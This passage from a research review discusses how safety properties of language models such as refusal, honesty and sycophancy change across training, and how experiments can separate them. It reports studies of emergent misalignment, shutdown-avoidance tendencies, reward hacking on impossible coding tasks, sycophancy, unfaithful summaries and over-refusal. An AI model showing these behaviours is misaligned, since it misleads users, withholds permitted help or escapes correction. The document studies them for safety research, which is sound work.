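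A single checkpoint also gives a poor estimate of its recipe's average. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the full set of six models per recipe. A single model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its recipe's average, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation among the recipes' averages. Using three base models lowered the error to 1.99 points. Post-training one base model twice would help much less, because both copies inherit whatever is unusual about their base. If the variance shares above apply, the error would fall only to about 3.1 points.

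The pattern is specific enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the most similar profile among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts.

All of these models come from one model family and have at most a billion parameters, and the experiment covers only refusal. The judge also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered its estimate of the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. However, the main finding doesn't depend entirely on the judge. The researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, and models from the same pretraining run still agreed more than models from different runs, by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

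Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, also found that average sycophancy changed far less than its pattern across questions. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 openly published training histories. In each trial, they wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as though the model had given it, and the user then either objected or made a neutral remark. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model dropped its verdict after an objection than after a neutral remark. Average sycophancy typically rose or fell by about 11 percentage points between the base model and the released model. After accounting for each model's behaviour without pressure, the base model's pattern across questions usually explained only about 3% of the remaining variation in the released model's pattern.

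Most of the pattern in the released models came from post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, using its checkpoint after direct preference optimization (DPO) as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. The best predictor among models with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%.

The pattern may depend on both the base model and the content of its post-training. This is the simplest way to reconcile the results of Chang and colleagues, which seem to trace the pattern to pretraining, with those of Huang and Cai, which seem to trace it to post-training. Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples, while Huang and Cai compared models with different post-training data and methods. However, the two studies also measured different properties.

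### Would honesty and refusal vary together?

The same design could show whether two safety properties are linked when the training data is the same. A researcher would give all 150 models an honesty test as well as the refusal test, and split each score into

$$x = \mu + R + B + S,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $R$ is the effect of the data recipe, $B$ is the effect of the particular pretraining run and $S$ is the effect of the post-training seed. The correlation between the $B$ parts of honesty and refusal would show whether runs that happened to produce more honest models also produced stricter ones. Differences in developers' effort could not explain such a correlation, because every model had the same post-training. With 25 recipes and three runs each, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.28 to be statistically significant. Even then, a chance feature of the run could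 have affected both.

Models this small may be poor subjects for an honesty test, because they often evade the question or have no consistent belief, as Llama 3.2 1B did on MASK. Larger models would be better, but Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model.

### Two scores that rise together

A cheaper option is to compare successive checkpoints from one run. The difficulty is that many scores rise steadily during training, and any two rising series will correlate. Here is an invented run:

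| Checkpoint | Honesty | Change | Refusal of harmful requests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | | 30 | |
| 2 | 44 | +4 | 34 | +4 |
| 3 | 52 | +8 | 38 | +4 |
| 4 | 56 | +4 | 46 | +8 |
| 5 | 64 | +8 | 54 | +8 |

The honesty and refusal scores correlate at 0.98 only because both rose. Their step-to-step changes have a correlation of exactly zero, and a large gain in honesty was no more likely to come with a large gain in refusal than with a small one.

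Correlating the changes between checkpoints removes a steady trend, but each change contains the measurement error of two scores. If every score had a standard error of 2 points, each change would have one of about 2.8, which is larger than the spread of the changes in the table. A sudden change in training, such as new data, can also move two unrelated properties at the same step. And if honesty affected refusal only after a delay, the changes in the two scores would not coincide. Comparing several runs would help with measurement error, but not with a sudden change that happens at the same step in every run.

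A run with only a few published stages provides too little data for either calculation. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports two scores across four post-training stages of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes the data and checkpoints. Sensitivity to incoherent methods in a source went from 0.44 to 0.39, 0.53 and 0.61. Sensitivity to made-up statistics went from 0.02 to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06. The two series correlate at about 0.97, but the sizes of the changes are more informative, because the first score rose by 0.17 overall while the second rose by only 0.04 and stayed close to zero.

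### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by copying one checkpoint and training the copies differently. The copies share the same earlier training, including its random effects, so any later differences between them must come from the new training or from chance.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model that was still in pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. They then gave all six copies the same post-training.

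After SFT, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. DPO on general-purpose preferences then cut refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. When Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train the two branches on an arithmetic task, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch, although both learned the task equally well.

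The order of the training data also affected how much refusal fell after DPO. In another comparison, two branches were trained on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by about 21 points in the branch that was trained on the safety text last and by about 36 points in the other. The advantage of the safety text also shrank as the amount of earlier training grew, from 9.1 points when the final text equalled about 1% of previous training to about 0.5 points when it equalled about 0.01%.

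The safety branch kept a general readiness to refuse. It also refused more harmless requests than the web branch and scored about 0.9 points lower on capability. Lu and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO with three seeds, so chance in those stages is an unlikely explanation. They also found a gap in the same direction in a second model family. Two checkpoints with nearly equal scores can therefore react differently to the same training, so a side effect measured on one may not appear in the other.

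### Properties that part company during post-training

Developers of open models often release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In many cases, the last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The checkpoints share a history, so they are easier to compare than unrelated models. But the data, the training method and the amount of training all change between stages, and developers usually publish only one run. A comparison can therefore show when a property changed, but not what caused the change.

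**Sycophancy and firmness.** A model can resist a user's suggestion because the suggestion hardly affects it, or because it was very sure of its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the two using the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers. If $\hat a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ is the one the user suggests, then

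$$\text{gap} = \log p(\hat a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}.$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 2, so it switches. If post-training raises the gap to 5 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion now affects it more. In the models Yao and colleagues tested, post-training made the preferred answer's typical lead two to twenty times as large. A lower rate of switching therefore largely reflected a stronger preference for the original answer.

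Yao and colleagues also found that two kinds of sycophancy appeared at different times. Base models already leaned towards an answer the user suggested with the question. The second kind, giving up an answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", was mostly absent until post-training. In Tülu 3, this behaviour peaked after SFT, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

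Huang and Cai, by contrast, found that most base models already gave in to objections. One likely reason is that their models were defending a verdict someone else had written, while Yao and colleagues tested the models' own correct answers. The two teams also used different questions and conversation formats.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured harmful output and over-refusal at several stages. The figures below are percentages, and lower is better in every column.

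| Model | Toxicity: base | Toxicity: SFT | Toxicity: released | Over-refusal: base | Over-refusal: SFT | Over-refusal: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 45.9 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10.1 | 52.5 |
| Apertus | 45.9 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Apertus v1.5 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 48.2 | – | 4.4 | 2.1 | – | 4.6 |

Olmo 3's toxicity fell mostly during SFT, but its over-refusal rose mostly afterward. Llama 3.1 became about as non-toxic as Apertus with hardly any over-refusal on this test, so toxicity and over-refusal need not change together.

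The over-refusal figures come from a single benchmark, OR-Bench. On four others, Olmo 3's over-refusal fell between SFT and release, for example from 10.4% to 3.2% on XSTest. Researchers who used only one benchmark could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of the later training, depending on which one they chose.

**Safety and faithfulness to a source.** A model asked to summarise a document should report what the document claims, even if the claim is false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what models believe. They measured how much less often a model faithfully reported the claim that conflicted with those beliefs. In Tülu 3 8B, this gap grew from 6.3 points after SFT to 26.1 after DPO, and in the 70B version from 4.2 to 31.2. Reinforcement learning did not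 close the gap. On safety topics, the share of summaries in which the 70B model reversed the document's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Such a summary may be closer to the facts, but it misleads the reader about the source.

Zahraei and colleagues then repeated the post-training of an 8B model without its safety data. After SFT, its score on safety tests was 49.6 instead of 88.2. After DPO, its faithfulness on safety topics was 7.5 points better than with the safety data, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. The safety data therefore explains part of the problem on safety topics, but little of the overall gap.

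DPO doesn't change every property this much. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that a small Llama model's positions on topics such as abortion formed during SFT and barely changed under three preference-training methods. The preference data probably matters more than the stage at which the developer uses it.

**Safety and knowledge.** *Olmo 3* (2025), the developer's technical report, gives results for a 32B reasoning model before and after a longer period of reinforcement learning. The model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while its scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and PopQA, each changed by only one point. Greater knowledge therefore probably does not explain the safety gain. Better instruction following is a more plausible explanation, because the model's score on IFBench, which tests that skill, rose from 47.6 to 68.1 over the same period.

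A change in a model's behaviour can reverse later in training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracks how often Olmo 3 favoured goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown as a means to some other end. Across 76 tasks, the rate was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, but only about 12% in the final model. Someone who compared only the SFT and final checkpoints would see the rate fall from 25% to about 12% and miss that it had nearly doubled in between.

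## How an experiment separates two properties

Olmo 3's developer changed several things at each stage of post-training, so nobody can tell from its checkpoints which change made the model safer. Researchers can find out by varying the training themselves and measuring every property after each change. To separate the properties, they need the effect of every intervention on every property, using the same difference in average outcomes as König and colleagues:

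$$E_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[y_j(a_i)] - \mathbb{E}[y_j(\varnothing)],$$

where $a_i$ is intervention $i$, $\varnothing$ is no intervention, and $y_j$ is the score for property $j$. Together the effects make a table with interventions as rows and properties as columns.

*HyperSafe* (2026), which presents a method for restoring safety to fine-tuned models, contains the figures for such a table. The method's developers trained it on data from 18 domains, then left out one category at a time. The last two columns give the resulting changes in percentage points.

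| Data left out | Domains removed | Task accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and chat | 2 | −0.2 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics and code | 3 | −0.3 | +0.03 |
| Question answering and reading | 3 | −0.6 | +0.10 |
| Instruction following | 6 | −0.2 | +4.83 |

Leaving out the instruction-following data raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.05% to 4.88% and hardly changed accuracy. This is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also need a result in which accuracy changed a lot and the rate of harmful responses stayed the same.

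### Where the idea comes from

Neuropsychologists developed the idea of double dissociation while studying people with brain injuries to work out which mental abilities are separate. In 1825, according to *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003), the French physician Bouillaud described the principle that two activities are separate if each can fail without the other. Hans-Lukas Teuber gave double dissociation its modern definition in 1955. He pointed out that an injury might impair a patient's ability to tell things apart by sight, but not by touch, only because sight was more vulnerable to that injury. A second patient with the opposite pattern would make this explanation much less likely.

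*Double Dissociation*, by Davies, describes two patients. After brain surgery, HM could not form new long-term memories, but he could still repeat six digits. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory at the time held that memories reached long-term storage through short-term memory. HM's case fitted this theory because he could have lost only the later step, but KF's case did not fit and persuaded researchers that there was another route to long-term storage.

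This reasoning assumes that healthy brains are organised alike and that injury removes parts without adding new ones. Models copied from a single checkpoint start out identical, but fine-tuning can add new behaviours. For example, it might teach a model to open every answer with a disclaimer, which could raise its refusal score without making it better at recognising harm.

### What can imitate a double dissociation

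Two tests of a single property can seem to measure separate properties if their scores respond to it differently. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical patients who have lost 25% and 70% of the same mental resource. The invented models below have lost 25% and 70% of one general safety disposition. The honesty score falls in proportion to the loss, while the refusal score stays high at first and then drops sharply.

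| | Disposition lost | Honesty | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 75 | 98 |
| Model B | 70% | 30 | 10 |

Model A can score higher on refusal than on honesty, and model B can do the opposite, even if both scores depend on a single property. This can happen when A beats B on both tests. Davies, drawing on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, explains that separating two properties requires comparing the models on each test, with A doing better on one and B on the other. A single property can't produce this crossover if having more of it never lowers either score, because the model with more would do at least as well on both tests.

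Safety scores often violate that condition. A stricter model refuses more harmful requests but answers fewer harmless ones, so a change in strictness alone produces a crossover. Kadlec and van Rooij recommend looking for a stronger pattern called a reversed association, in which two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. Suppose training on matched harmful and harmless prompts improved both scores, while a stricter system prompt improved one and worsened the other. A single cause could not explain both results if increasing it always raised a given score or always lowered it.

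A score close to its limit can also hide an effect. The rate of harmful responses in the *HyperSafe* experiment started at 0.05%, so no intervention could have reduced it noticeably. The ablations also removed different amounts of data, which may explain part of the difference. Leaving out instruction following removed six domains, while the other ablations removed two or three.

Training data can also have a ceiling effect. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small neural network to read words aloud and then gave it extra practice on single items. Practice on "dint" improved its reading of "tint", while practice on "pint" worsened it. Practice on the made-up word "wint" had no effect, because the network already read "wint" almost perfectly and so hardly changed. Similarly, if a model has already mastered the honesty data it is trained on, refusal may stay the same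 only because the training hardly changes the model at all.

Whether a gap between two scores is unusual depends on how closely the scores correlate, as Bates and colleagues emphasise. If two standardised scores are uncorrelated, they will differ by at least one standard deviation in nearly half of all models. If they correlate at 0.9, they will differ by that much in only about one model in 40. Noisy tests lower the correlation and so produce more apparent dissociations.

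Even a genuine crossover doesn't prove that two properties have separate mechanisms. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice produced opposite deficits by damaging neural networks that had no separate modules. Bullinaria argues that some such results came from networks so small that single units acted as modules, and that others can arise from differences in how often a network was trained on each item. Davies repeats a simpler example from Shallice, in which two people have blind spots in different parts of their vision. They form a double dissociation, but nobody would conclude that each part of the visual field has its own system. Developers can often accept this uncertainty, because in practice they need to know whether training can change one property without changing the other.

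### A factorial experiment

Suppose a researcher has three datasets, meant to increase honesty, refusal of harmful requests and resistance to sycophancy. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The researcher trains copies of one checkpoint on every combination with three seeds each, for 24 runs in total. These are invented average scores, with the noise left out:

| Honesty data | Refusal data | Anti-sycophancy data | Honesty score | Refusal score |
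|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 50 | 60 |
| yes | no | no | 60 | 64 |
| no | yes | no | 51 | 72 |
| no | no | yes | 53 | 58 |
| yes | yes | no | 61 | 76 |
| yes | no | yes | 63 | 62 |
| no | yes | yes | 54 | 70 |
| yes | yes | yes | 64 | 74 |

The 12 runs with honesty data average 62 on honesty, and the 12 without it average 52, so the main effect of the data is 10 points. On refusal, the same two groups average 69 and 65, so the data also has a side effect of 4 points. The other two datasets don't distort these figures, because each is present in exactly half the runs in each group.

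If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, every main effect has a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 1.2.$$

A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points.

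The design is efficient because every run contributes to all three comparisons. If the researcher instead divided the 24 runs between a baseline and three groups with one dataset each, each comparison would be between six runs and six others, with a standard error of 1.7. Matching the factorial design's precision would take 48 runs. The researcher can also use the factorial design to estimate interactions between datasets, such as honesty data working less well alongside refusal data. These estimates are less precise, with a standard error of 2.4, because each is the difference between two effects that are themselves estimated from six runs against six.

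Comparing twenty-four existing models would be much less informative, because their properties correlate, many of the models are related, and their developers chose the training data for reasons that may also have affected the scores. In the experiment, the three datasets are uncorrelated by design, so the variance inflation factor is 1, and neither the developer nor the release date can influence which run gets which data. However, the results describe only one checkpoint. Using a different base model for each of the three repetitions would give some idea of how widely the results apply.

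### A case where correlation misled

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. They trained small language models on artificial languages produced by probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between states and emit symbols with fixed probabilities. Because they knew each machine exactly, they could measure how well a model had learned any part of it. They wanted to know how a model's error on one symbol or state depends on the number of examples in its training data.

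One of their machines shows why this is difficult. It produces either strings made only of the letter a, or strings that start with b and contain an odd number of b's. A single setting controls how common each kind is, but it also changes the average length of the strings. If a model is trained on few strings with b's and handles them badly, the cause could be the shortage of examples, the change in length, or the difficulty of telling odd counts from even ones.

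For the correlational estimate, the team drew data from many machines, counted the examples and compared the counts with the errors. For the causal estimate, they made the machines produce an exact number of examples. The two estimates are

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid D\in\mathcal{P}] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(D\in\mathcal{P})],$$

where $M$ is the error, $D$ is the training data and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of datasets with a given count. The correlational average gives extra weight to machines that tend to produce that count naturally. The causal average, marked by $do$, keeps every machine at its original weight.

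The team generated 952 random machines with 50 states each and applied the intervention to 97 of them. When they set the number of examples of a symbol themselves, the error fell as the number grew. In the correlational data, the error rose until around 250 examples and then fell. The machines that naturally produced few examples happened to be easier to learn. Someone with only the correlational data might have concluded that a few extra examples make learning worse.

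Comparing similar machines did not solve the problem. When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues kept one machine's structure fixed and varied only its probabilities, the estimates still differed for most of the states they examined, in some cases by about a factor of ten at low counts. That comparison resembles looking only at models from the same family. Ordinary text is harder to study this way because nobody can count examples of honesty exactly, but comparing released models could mislead in the same way. For example, if developers who use little refusal data tend to have base models that are easy to make safe, refusal data will look less useful than it is.

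### One dataset, several properties

The researcher in the factorial experiment assigns data rather than a property, and the same data can have different effects in different settings. *DataRx* (2026) reports that mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data clearly helped for some combinations of model and task, did little for others, and made some models less safe.

If the effects are stable and add up, the researcher can still work out how to change one property alone. These are the effects from the factorial example, per dose of data:

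| | Honesty | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One dose of honesty data | +10 | +4 |
| One dose of refusal data | +1 | +12 |

To raise honesty by 10 points and keep refusal fixed, the researcher needs $a$ doses of honesty data and $b$ doses of refusal data such that

$$10a + b = 10, \qquad 4a + 12b = 0.$$

The solution is $a \approx 1.03$ and $b \approx -0.34$. The negative dose means removing about a third of a dose of refusal data to cancel the side effect of the honesty data. This is possible only if the original training mixture contains that much refusal data, and it assumes that removing data exactly reverses the effect of adding it. The side effect of 4 points has a standard error of 1.2, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.6 points, and the amount to remove anywhere from 0.12 to 0.58 doses.

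The method fails when the rows of the table are nearly proportional. Suppose one dose of honesty data added 10 points of honesty and 8 of refusal, and one dose of refusal data added 9 and 7.5. Raising honesty by 10 points without changing refusal would then require adding 25 doses of honesty data and removing about 27 doses of refusal data. If the 7.5 were really 7, it would require removing 35 doses of honesty data and adding 40 of refusal data. No realistic number of runs would settle a difference of half a point, so these two datasets can't separate the properties, and the researcher needs a different intervention.

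### Controls

In the factorial experiment, runs with all three datasets would get more training than runs with none. A compute-matched baseline fixes this by giving every run the same number of training steps, with neutral data replacing any missing dataset.

The choice of neutral data matters because fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusal. To find out why, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary questions, using either answers from other sources or, as a kind of placebo, the model's own answers. The model's own answers led to much less harmful behaviour, even though the training procedure was the same. Most of the damage therefore came from the content or format of the new answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. A researcher testing honesty data could use a similar placebo that pairs the same questions with answers of the same length and style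 that teach nothing about honesty.

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour without retraining, needs random directions as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 points at one steering strength and 7.8 at another. Comparing the chosen direction only with no steering would have counted this general disturbance as part of its effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls: random directions of equal size, directions derived from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disrupt answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while each kind of control shifted it by close to zero.

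The table of effects should also have a column for basic competence. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then also answered safety questions with a single letter. An automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, so a loss of competence looked like a loss of safety.

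### Showing that a property stayed the same

A dissociation requires evidence that one property did not change, and "no significant difference" doesn't provide it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference. The usual remedy is an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin $m$, the largest change that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out both an effect of $-m$ or lower and an effect of $+m$ or higher. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the effect lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

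The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is only about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores.

In the factorial example, refusal data raised honesty by 1 point. The 90% interval runs from about −1.1 to 3.1 points, so the effect is not significantly different from zero, but the result narrowly fails a 3-point equivalence test because the interval extends past 3. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin the data support instead of a simple pass or fail. Here, that margin would be 3.1 points. If refusal data had no effect on honesty, 24 runs would establish equivalence within 3 points only about half the time. Forty runs, or five seeds per combination, would do so about 85% of the time.

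### When one property causes another

Randomly assigning the honesty data can show that the data increased refusal. Concluding that greater honesty caused the increase also requires assuming that the data affects refusal only by making the model more honest. Economists and statisticians call this assumption the exclusion restriction. If it holds, each extra point of honesty adds 4/10 = 0.4 points of refusal. The assumption would fail if, for example, the honesty data included refusals to write lies, since a model could learn to refuse directly from those.

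A second dataset that also raises honesty can partly check whether honesty itself raises refusal. In the invented results, the anti-sycophancy data raised honesty by 3 points. If each point of honesty raised refusal by 0.4 points, refusal should have risen by 1.2 points, but it fell by 2. The gap of 3.2 points is a little over two standard errors, so at least one of the datasets probably affects refusal other than through honesty. Matching ratios would have supported the honesty explanation without proving it, because both datasets could share some other feature that raises refusal, such as a cautious tone.

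A dissociation can also be evidence against a causal link. If training on a dataset greatly increased honesty and an equivalence test showed almost no change in refusal, honesty probably has little effect on refusal in that model. However, the same result could occur if the dataset also directly lowered refusal by about as much as the increase in honesty raised it.

Results from fine-tuning may also not apply to the kind of training a researcher wants to study. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where experimenters often fine-tune a model on the same documents several times to study what it would memorise from seeing them once in pretraining. Repetition makes memorisation much more likely, so these experiments overestimate how much private information leaks. Similarly, adding honesty data to a finished model may have different side effects from including it in the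 original post-training.

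## What training on one property does to the others

Few researchers have run a full factorial experiment on safety properties. Most train a model on one narrow kind of data, or on several traits at once, and then test properties that the data didn't cover. In some of these experiments, several properties got better or worse together, and in others one improved while another got worse.

### Emergent misalignment

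Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training changing a model's behavior in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. Each paired an ordinary request for Python code with an answer containing a security flaw, which the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

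The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the team had picked the eight because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore a better guide to how broad the effect is.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. In the second dataset, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user said it was for teaching. The misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the model was learning from the apparent intent behind the code.

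Later results make the second control less clear. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data did give misaligned answers when a prompt described the task as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on educational code, the reverse of the original order.

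### Where the effect appears

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment from code to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice answered "Rob a bank" when asked for ways to make money quickly.

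The same effect appeared in several fields when a reasoning model was rewarded for wrong answers through reinforcement learning. This makes it less likely that the effect comes from models copying a malicious tone in example answers, because a reward is only a score.

Training on insecure code has had less consistent effects on open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one version of each of 12 open models on secure code and another on insecure code, using two random seeds. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure version did significantly worse than its secure version. In one test, models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure version described threatening the person with a gun.

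Three of the 12 models showed the effect with one seed, and only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports a fall in alignment in four large models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models).

Size is not the only factor, since Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on bad advice made 14-billion-parameter models give misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The format of the training data may explain part of the difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same content as either advice or programming tasks, and the programming format caused about half as much misalignment on average. Insecure code may therefore be a weak trigger partly because it looks so unlike the test questions.

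The broad misalignment also appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the insecure coding skill. In the seven runs where it occurred, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one. By then, the insecure models had learned 93% of the skill on average.

### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

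A property may seem unchanged because the test prompts don't resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when a system prompt told the model to put its answers to the same questions in a Python template, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

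*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became noticeably misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. The other five may have been unaffected, or they may have been misaligned only in conversations resembling the bad advice. The standard questions for testing misalignment can't distinguish these possibilities.

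### Beneficial traits in 5% of the training data

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour also spreads. They used a language model to write conversations in 12 fields, from health to engineering, each designed around one of 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). Every conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, the user asks whether a study the model cited earlier, on turmeric for Crohn's disease, really exists, and a good answer withdraws the claim.

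The team then ran reinforcement learning on copies of the same OpenAI model. They trained a baseline copy only on standard data and, for the other copies, replaced 5% of that data with new conversations. All copies used the same amount of compute. The table compares three of the other copies with the baseline.

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Tests | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change, in points |
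|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 fields | beneficial traits | 53 independent tests | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 |
| Health only | beneficial traits | 19 tests outside health | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 |
| All 12 fields | general helpfulness | 10 representative tests | – | 0 | – | – |

The counts of significant results are corrected for the number of tests, to limit the expected share of false positives among them. The 53 tests cover deception, reward hacking, safety and health, and other researchers wrote many of them. The paper does not name the three that got significantly worse.

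In the last row, the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and none of the ten tests improved significantly. Seven of them did with the beneficial-trait reward, so the conversations alone were not enough to produce the improvement.

The reported error bars cover only variation between test samples, not chance differences between training runs, and a lucky run could improve many scores at once. However, the mixed run, the health-only run, and a run without any health or science conversations all did much better than the baseline, and the last of these improved on health tests. The baseline doesn't seem to have been unusually bad, since the run with the helpfulness reward scored about the same.

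Sixteen of the tests used prompts from real conversations. The average gain on these was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may partly have learned to do well on prompts that look like tests. Real conversations may also leave less room for improvement, so we can't tell from the difference alone how much of the gain would carry over to ordinary use.

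Greater capability might also explain some of the gains. The trained model scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these results as evidence that the training did not harm capability. But a more capable model might make fewer factual errors, which would raise some of the 53 scores even if its honesty had not changed.

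### From health advice to computer code

The health-only run is the strongest evidence of transfer between fields, because the model improved on two tests unrelated to medicine. The largest reported gain was on a test of whether the model cheats when given an impossible coding task, where the score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. On a separate test, honesty in the model's written reasoning improved by 6.8 points.

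However, this experiment changed the field of the conversations and did not isolate a trait. One of the 15 traits is pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules, which is nearly the same as not cheating on a coding task. If the health conversations covered all the traits, as the full dataset did, the model may have learned that behaviour directly and applied it to code. The result would then show that one property transferred from health to programming, not that training on one property, such as truthfulness, improved another.

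Separating the 15 traits with a factorial experiment would take at least 16 training runs, assuming their effects are roughly additive. With so few runs, an interaction between two traits could be mistaken for the effect of a third.

### Warmth and accuracy

Some properties move in opposite directions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound friendlier. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports that the training data consisted of 1,617 real conversations. The researchers rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same.

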